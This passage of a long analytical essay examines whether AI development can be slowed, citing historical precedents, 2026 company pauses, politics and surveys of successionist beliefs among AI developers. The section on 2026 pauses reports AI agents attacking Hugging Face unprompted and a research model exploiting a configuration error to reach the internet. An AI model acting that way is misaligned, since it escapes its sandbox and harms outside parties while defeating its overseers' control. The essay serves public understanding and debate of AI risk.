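This is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than their admirers think. Without Bell, people would still have had telephones. By the same reasoning, an AI company that closes on principle will probably change little by itself. But people wanted telephones and aluminium, and no government was trying to prevent them, so these cases can't show what happens when governments do try.

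The Aztec example also shows that inventions can arrive at very different times in different societies, even if their order is fixed. In 1519 the Spanish had iron tools, a technology well over 2,000 years old in Europe, and the Aztecs had none. Isolation caused that gap, not a decision to reject iron.

Barnett and colleagues argue on economic grounds that people who resist a technology can restrain it only if something else does its job nearly as well. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and many countries built them. In their view, AI that can do entire jobs has no good substitute either. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Companies that only assist workers would therefore lose to companies that replace workers,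 and a country that refused AI would fall far behind.

Two of their examples are weaker than they look. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years, because the software spread over the internet. Published AI models can spread the same way, but training a new frontier model takes huge data centres full of chips that very few factories can make. Governments also failed to prevent nuclear weapons, but they have done much better at limiting their spread and use. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. This is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because a single superintelligence might act on its own, unlike a warhead, which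 someone has to launch.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and they describe their own choice as whether to hasten automation. This is a major concession for anyone who worries about safety, because a few more years of research could determine whether the first superintelligence does what its makers intend. Barnett and colleagues think delay would be a mistake because AI could bring cures for billions of people now alive, but the desirability of automation has no bearing on whether it is inevitable.

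### Replies to determinism

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objects that the essay ignores how humanity's ability to act together could change. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, but thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose its path through the possible technologies. Some history supports this view. Two centuries ago the world had hardly any permanent international organisations, and today inspectors from one visit nuclear sites in countries that distrust each other. But such institutions took decades to build, usually after a disaster, and many people expect superintelligence much sooner. Kulveit's reply refutes the claim that nobody could ever steer technology, but gives less reason to think that people will manage it in time.

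Drago makes the more modest claim in *Technocalvinism* that people can develop some technologies before others, even if they can't prevent any of them forever. This idea is also behind Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, and it is compatible with most of what Barnett and colleagues say about simultaneous invention.

Another reply is that the same technology can lead to very different societies. *Human agency at stake* discusses a critique by Ilija Lichkovski, who argues that determinism leaves room for historical accidents and that outcomes diverge. Nuclear power fits his view, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and shut its plants down.

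A determinist need not be glad about full automation. *Water above the ocean* says that determinism is the reason to be concerned. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, those citizens will have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they have left. Barnett and colleagues end by telling readers to be glad about full automation, but they say that competition and profit make it inevitable, and neither guarantees that people will share in the results.

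### Technologies that people have held back

Biologists set the best-known precedent for a pause. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, which governments relaxed as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by bacteria carrying recombinant DNA.

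As with AI today, the researchers at Asilomar themselves warned of a hazard that nobody could measure. But they had little money at stake, and most depended on public funds that a government could withhold. They could also test the danger safely, using weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories. They never meant to give the technology up, so Asilomar is a precedent for slowing AI down but not for renouncing superintelligence.

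Human cloning comes closer to renunciation. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned human, and many countries forbid human cloning. Barnett and colleagues accept this as a counterexample but point out that clones would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. A government that cloned its best scientists would wait a generation for the results and might not get good scientists, while a company can profit from a better AI model within weeks. Cloning also fails often and endangers the babies, so doctors have had little reason to attempt it.

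Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case is a worrying precedent for AI because a single laboratory broke a norm that nearly everyone else was keeping. But nobody has confirmed another such birth outside his project, so the norm survived its first serious breach. Parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead, whereas AI has no comparable substitute. A breach that produces a few children also leaves time to respond, which one company's uncontrolled superintelligence might not.

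AI is easier to restrain than gene editing in one way, because a data centre that draws as much power as a city is harder to hide than an illegal experiment in a few rooms of a fertility clinic. The large difference is in the rewards for breaking the rules. None of the three biological technologies offered a quick, decisive advantage, so people who expect AI to offer one can't use them to predict whether restraint on AI would hold.

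### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies themselves began to hold back. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training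 Following Security Strengthenings*.

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

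Both companies made these decisions alone, and no law required them, which shows that competition leaves companies some freedom, but not that it leaves them much. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors in its share prospectus, and that it kept releasing products. A false statement in the prospectus could have brought legal trouble, so the delay is probably real.

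Its effect on the pace of AI is small. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At that speed, a year with a six-week halt in all progress would still produce about 21 months of progress at the old rate.

### Calls for pacing

Over the summer, Amodei had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that companies first give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on standards and limits, and finally democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wanted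 to slow progress, not halt it, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

"Pacing the Frontier" is also the title of an open letter by employees of AI companies. Employees have influence out of proportion to their numbers because the companies compete to hire them. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. After a few did so, he said, those companies became much more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff can make companies more cautious even while they are rushing to win customers.

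Support at the top of the industry has grown since 2023, when neither Amodei nor Sam Altman signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. This time Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all backed Amodei, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. This contradicts Sutton's third step, at least as a statement of intent, since it means stopping at some level above human ability. They haven't said where that level is, and they want to measure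 it largely by how well a model predicts text, which may be a poor guide to how much power the model could gain.

OpenAI also complained that its September pause had hurt its competitive position and that it could not tell whether other companies were meeting similar standards. How much this matters depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3, racing each other at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If each values racing while the other slows down at 4, each will race regardless of what it expects the other to do, and only a rule with penalties can stop them. If each values it at 2, perhaps because winning with unsafe AI would bring little benefit, each does better to slow down whenever it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

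Amodei's evaluators would help most in the second situation, because they could assure each company that the other was keeping its word. The first situation calls for legislation, which he now also wants. His proposals include blocking models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

### Trump, China and the limits of agreement

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two days after Amodei's September essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he sees leadership in AI as central to the rivalry with China, and that Congress is divided. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (*US opposes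 globalist regulation of AI*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In the same remarks he called AI almost completely good but said its bad elements needed very careful management. His government has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents, so his firm opposition to limits on speed does not extend to all cooperation.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was critical too, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China.

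Trump's refusal supports the first of Sutton's steps, but it is one president's policy, and a later government could reverse it. His reason for refusing may also be mistaken. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. They learn from American models and copy methods that have already worked. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are rough, and a lead of a year or so could allow only a limited delay, but they suggest that the United States could slow down for a while without first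 reaching an agreement with China.

Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be made safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Such a pause would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. The other two reasons would remain, but they are reasons to want to build powerful AI and don't show that people couldn't stop.

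## Who holds these beliefs, and do they steer AI development?

If people can stop building ever more powerful AI, what its developers want matters a great deal. Beliefs about posthumans and machine successors matter most if many AI developers hold them, or if the believers have made decisions that others in their place would not have made.

### What surveys have asked

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a widely read post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or far higher. These figures are forecasts and don't show what researchers want. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 20 per cent may be working to prevent it.

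The most widely quoted forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In 2023 it asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5 per cent, which IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports as the average among 2,778 published researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents gave 5 per cent or more, and criticises the way AI Impacts framed the question. The mean was about 16 per cent because some researchers gave very high answers. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. The question also combines two very different outcomes, so a researcher who expected humans to live comfortably under the rule of machines could have given a high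 answer without expecting anyone to die.

In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, they gave an average of 24 per cent to "extremely good", 26 to "on balance good", 18 to "more or less neutral", 17 to "on balance bad" and 14 to "extremely bad". The questionnaire gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so a researcher who hoped that machines would replace humanity had no good way to say so.

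Many successionists' views also depend on machines being conscious. In a 2025 study, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median researcher said 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100, and the median member of the public said 30 and 60 per cent. Many researchers therefore accept this premise, but someone can expect conscious machines and still strongly oppose giving them control of the world.

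Surveys of the public bear more directly on the dispute. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 American adults, and 61 per cent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed over a thousand Americans the same year and found that 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent a ban on sentient AI. Merging with machines is also unpopular. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain implants that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use of the implants would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad and the rest were unsure. Few respondents had experience of these technologies, so their opinions could change.

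When people judge human extinction, most seem to think first of the deaths, which a gentle replacement of the kind Derek Shiller imagines would avoid. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people in Britain to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80 per cent to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80 per cent. But among people who read that the survivors would go on to a future better than today's in every way, about three quarters thought so. Nobody in these surveys was asked whether it would be good for flourishing machines to take humanity's place, so the surveys do not measure successionism itself.

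### Estimates of how many developers accept replacement

People often cite an estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers accept the replacement of humanity. It seems to come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and "maybe as high as 10%", seemed okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

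Critch's estimate is weak evidence for any particular number. If he had talked to 300 people, his range would correspond to between three and thirty of them. He didn't choose them at random or ask them all the same question. Because he is known for worrying about extinction, he may hear more provocative remarks about it than most people do, but some colleagues may also have hidden such opinions from him.

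Critch's category is also broad. He thinks successionism can come from hatred of humanity, devotion to an artificial lover or the idea that AI systems are humanity's children, but also from selfishness and short-sightedness. An executive who thinks only about next year's profits might qualify without wanting humanity to end. In the same post, Critch predicted that 1 to 10 per cent of all humans would come to tolerate an economy that has no place for people. This forecast is separate from his estimate for developers.

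AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay, attributes later and more exact figures to Critch. About 5 per cent of AI professionals supposedly think that humans should go extinct because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10 per cent because AI will be morally superior. The essay describes no survey for these figures and doesn't say whether the two groups overlap. If they don't, the total is 15 per cent, well above the top of Critch's 2024 range. One well-connected researcher's impressions make it likely that successionists are more than a handful of eccentrics, but can't show whether they make up 1 per cent of AI professionals or 15.

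In 2025 the writer David A. Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in an essay for the Wall Street Journal. He had assumed that AI leaders were either optimists about alignment or pessimists who wanted a pause, and was surprised to meet people who asked what the big deal was. Landymore reports that Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer who attacked "cybernetic totalism" in 2000, told Price that few people hold this belief but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows the industry well, but he has criticised it for decades, and Landymore's article doesn't name the people he meant. Richard Sutton, the most distinguished person in Price's essay, doesn't decide what any of the largest AI companies build.

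Some believers may keep quiet to protect their jobs. In 2025 Michael Druggan, who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI, expressed views sympathetic to successionism on X. Shortly afterwards he announced, as quoted by AI Frontiers, that he no longer worked there because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". If others stayed silent as a result, public statements understate how common the belief is. The episode also suggests successionists can't count on their employers' sympathy, although xAI may be unusual, since Musk had quarrelled with Larry Page over this subject.

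Critch thinks that even a small group could do enormous harm. He gives humanity a 15 per cent chance of surviving AI. He sees a 35 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first AGI systems, and another 50 per cent from a slower process he calls industrial dehumanization. In that process, automated mines, factories and freight companies would increasingly serve each other, while industries that exist for people, such as farming and health care, would decline. People who didn't mind this would gain wealth and power by helping it along, but eventually they would die too.

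A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another copy of Critch's post, objected that most of the world's economic and political power is held by people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If so, the main danger would be that these people fail to see what is happening or to agree on a remedy, and the wishes of a few successionists would matter little. The objection is good as long as power stays with them, but Critch argues that power would gradually move to the people with the fewest scruples.

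### Why a developer might find successionism comforting

Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher who answered the founders of Mechanize, has tried to explain why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. His 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* starts from a conflict in the minds of AI developers. Most have heard the argument that people could not control machines much more powerful than themselves, yet they keep making AI more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. Other feelings add to the discomfort, such as grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe and fear of ending up on the losing side of history.

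Kulveit expects ideas that relieve these tensions to spread. The ideal one would make developers heroes, put them on the winning side and promise a good future. Successionism does all of this by letting developers see AI as a worthy heir and themselves as its parents. It draws on attitudes and ideas already in circulation, including contempt for humans as clever apes, the moral prestige of campaigns against racism and speciesism, Hans Moravec's idea of AIs as our "mind children" and the belief that progress is inevitable. Kulveit adds that chatbots may help spread it, since a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious can win their care and attention. He grants that developers more commonly comfort themselves in other ways, such as by saying that the risk is low or that it is better for good people to build AGI first.

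Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed that such forces are powerful but thought the essay was probably a small step backwards. He considered it bad form to explain the psychology of one's opponents before answering their arguments. He called Kulveit's method a new weapon for the safety camp and pointed out that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. People who warn of extinction, for example, also get to be heroes and belong to a small group that sees what everyone else has missed. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism and had made notes for an essay about it.

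Ngo is right that this kind of explanation can't show who is correct, since a comforting belief can still be true. But a survey could test a prediction of Kulveit's account. He thinks the tension is strongest among people close to AGI development and grows as AGI approaches, so successionism should be most common in the leading companies and should be spreading. Moravec doesn't fit this pattern very well, because he was already content for machines to inherit the world in 1988, when AGI seemed remote and AI researchers had much less reason to feel guilty.

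### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, most AI researchers avoided talking about human-level machines. Legg had already suggested a term for such machines, "artificial general intelligence", to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book he edited with Cassio Pennachin. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) credits Goertzel and Pennachin with coining the term, though the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

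DeepMind's first funding came through the small circle of people who took the idea seriously. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Elon Musk also invested, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about human extinction.

Legg did not expect the project to be safe. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, quotes the exchange. Legg had argued in 2008 that whoever built AGI first would decide how it turned out. That argument better explains why he would start work on something so dangerous than the hope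 of profit alone, or a wish to see humanity replaced, since he treated extinction as a risk.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. Page was Google's chief executive at the time, so a belief in digital successors would more likely have influenced this decision than any other. But Facebook had also tried to buy DeepMind, which suggests that commercial rivalry was enough to motivate the purchase. DeepMind's founders made Google promise to keep their technology out of weapons. In February 2025 Google dropped its own public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, citing global competition.

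OpenAI began largely out of fear of Google. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI from being developed, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk had his own reasons after his quarrel with Page. The two men and several researchers launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit. Its backers pledged $1 billion, and its founders said it would not need to make money for investors.

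Although Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that safety had to come first, Altman credited him in a February 2023 tweet with helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". The founders acted on the belief that superintelligence was possible and would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The belief that machines ought to replace humanity appears in OpenAI's history mainly as something Musk wanted to prevent.

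The founders also needed money for computers. By 2017 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, and in 2019, after Musk had left, OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Belsunces Gonçalves lists a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The same paper cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when it could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Profit suits a contract because accountants can measure it, but under this test a system that matched humans at every task would not count as AGI if it couldn't make that much money.

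### Accelerationists and the American government

Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz announced their support for Donald Trump in July 2024. After the election, Andreessen said he was spending about half of his time at Trump's home in Florida, where he helped with technology and economic policy. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at their firm, a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. Within days of taking office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and issued one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

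The firm also spends heavily on elections. In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules and opposes those who want stricter state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

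The accelerationists have achieved more through the White House than through Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court.

It is hard to find a case in this record where philosophy and financial interest led people to different positions. An investment firm that owns shares in AI companies gains from light regulation, whatever its partners believe about the destiny of the universe. Anthropic's critics say the rules it favours would benefit Anthropic too. Trump had his own reasons for wanting fast progress, above all the rivalry with China, so donors may have been encouraging him to do what he already intended. Donors' influence is clearest in appointments and in the details of his orders, where officials rely on people who know the industry.

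### What AI leaders write and read

Three recent studies look for ideology in the language of AI leaders. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, used the most systematic method. The doctrine in the title is an excessive trust in technology as the superior way to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 executives and investors with great power over AI, picked the seven who had written most substantially about its effects on society, and chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled individual sentences, for instance as promising a utopia, dismissing a concern or proposing a remedy that was not technological. He then counted the labels per thousand words, gave some of them double weight, and calculated two scores for each text:

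**Adherence = pro − anti**

**Balance = smaller of the two ÷ (pro + anti)**

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. Balance ranges from zero for a completely one-sided text to one half for an evenly divided one.

The leaders differed widely. Andreessen's two texts were extreme examples of one-sided enthusiasm, while Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable engine of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledged no risks. Five of the seven authors scored higher on adherence in their later text. Sundar Pichai of Google, for example, argued for regulation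 in 2020 and by 2025 was writing about a golden age of innovation.

Two texts are very little evidence of a trend in anyone's thinking, and Pérez-Urbina warns that an author may have been addressing a different audience. His scoring also counts a technical remedy in favour of the doctrine even when the remedy is sensible, such as better security software. Trusting technology also does not imply wanting it to replace humans, since someone can expect machines to cure every disease and still want humans to own the machines.

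He attributes the change mainly to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and American rivalry with China, and makes no claim about how the texts affected society. Altman's score rose steeply between two essays published in the same year. Deep convictions don't usually change that fast, so this looks more like Altman adapting his language to circumstances than running his company according to a philosophy.

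Belsunces Gonçalves makes the bolder claim that talk of AGI directs investment and policy. The paper defines "deep hype" as promises about a future so distant and vague that hardly anyone can check them. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but deep hype can attract money for decades. It relies on nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people will use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Venture capitalists are used to betting on things that don't exist yet, so uncertainty attracts them. Warnings of extinction serve the same purpose as promises of abundance, because both make AGI seem enormously important and its makers indispensable.

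This is a theoretical paper illustrated with quotations, and it offers no test to distinguish hype from sincere belief. It also gets an important sequence wrong, placing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman testified to the Senate, when the letter came almost two months before his testimony. Some of the promises are easier to check than the paper suggests because they come with dates, such as Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028.

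The timing of Microsoft's investments gives the theory partial support. OpenAI had little to sell when Microsoft invested in 2019, so Microsoft must have been paying largely for a promise. Its far larger investment came in January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, which already had tens of millions of users.

*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that several AI leaders admire the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a society without money or compulsory work. Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described and named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after Culture spaceships. Mark Zuckerberg chose one of the novels for his book club. Hassabis has called the series the best picture of a future after AGI, and Amodei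 discusses it in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The abstract also lists Altman as a declared admirer, but the paper's evidence in his case is that commentators associate OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, so his popularity among billionaires is surprising. Boucher and McAvan suggest that his books reassure these readers. In the novels, the machines that govern are kind, and a secret service called Special Circumstances does wicked things for good ends. A reader could take this as permission to accept mass unemployment or the loss of democratic control on the way to abundance. Boucher and McAvan think fiction gives these men ready-made images for justifying plans and describing the future, though they say it does not strictly determine what the men do.

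That modest claim is reasonable, because Amodei does use Banks in this way. But the novels can't explain much of what AI leaders do, since Musk, Hassabis, Amodei and Zuckerberg all enjoyed them and have run their companies very differently. The novels are also poor evidence that their fans want AI to replace humanity, because humans in the Culture live for centuries in great comfort, though they have given up the leading role.

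### Profit and competition

A simpler explanation is that companies build AI because they expect to sell it and fear that rivals will sell it first. The sums are large enough to motivate people who hold none of these beliefs. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at more than $40 billion that month. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before.

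These planned investments were almost seven times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the four giants also earn money from their own AI services and use the equipment for other things. Still, nobody would spend that much without expecting AI to become much more valuable than it is now. That expectation is a belief about markets. Employers around the world pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, and AGI by definition could do a great deal of that work. An investor who cared only about money would have good reason to want AGI.

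Someone who wants AGI for the good of the universe still needs revenue from customers to pay for chips, so belief and commercial motives can lead to the same decision. The table therefore compares the two explanations on decisions where they differ.

| Decision | Expected if belief steers | Expected if profit and competition steer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to pursue AGI in 2010, with no product in sight | Believers start anyway | Most companies wait | DeepMind's founders started |
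| How to organise OpenAI | As a non-profit | As a company with investors | It began as a non-profit and added a company after four years |
| How much the technology giants spend on AI | It depends on their leaders' views about AGI | All of them spend heavily once there are customers and rivals | All four plan to spend far more than before |
| Whether to keep staff who welcome replacement in public | Successionist leaders keep them | Companies avoid the embarrassment | Druggan left xAI after his posts |
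| Whether to delay a model when no incident forces it | Leaders who fear AI delay it | Companies press on | Anthropic delayed training by at least six weeks |

Belief best explains the first and last rows of the table and OpenAI's original form, though other explanations are possible even there. Venture capitalists regularly back companies that have no product, and Anthropic may gain customers and recruits from a reputation for caution. Profit and competition better explain the other rows, and they also explain the size of the industry. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, joined the race though neither was founded on a theory of superintelligence.

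Belief in AGI may have started the AI race some years earlier than profit alone would have. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, having developed it to improve machine translation, which had obvious commercial uses. Someone would probably have tried making such models much larger even without that belief. But OpenAI did so first, with money that donors and investors had given it to pursue AGI, and ChatGPT then led Google to merge its two main AI laboratories in 2023.

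In all these cases the influential belief was that AGI was possible, valuable or dangerous. The belief that AI should replace humanity is different, because a company gains nothing if its customers disappear. Someone who wanted replacement would have the most freedom in decisions that make little difference to sales. Customers care whether an AI writes good software, but few of them will ask how it would weigh human survival against the happiness of future machines. The people who decide what values to train into it therefore face little market pressure on such questions.

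An essay in AI Frontiers warns that many of these people are utilitarians, who might prefer a universe full of blissful machines to one with humans in it. The essay's evidence is mostly personal ties. Amodei, for example, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, who helped found effective altruism's main organisations and now works at Anthropic. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, who wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. But Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator, and Forethought doesn't build AI systems.

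The rules that companies write for their models are better evidence of whether these beliefs steer AI development than their employees' friendships are. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published long documents about how their models should behave, and both include human oversight of AI among the basic principles. A successionist would probably not have chosen that principle, though only tests of the models can show how well the training worked.
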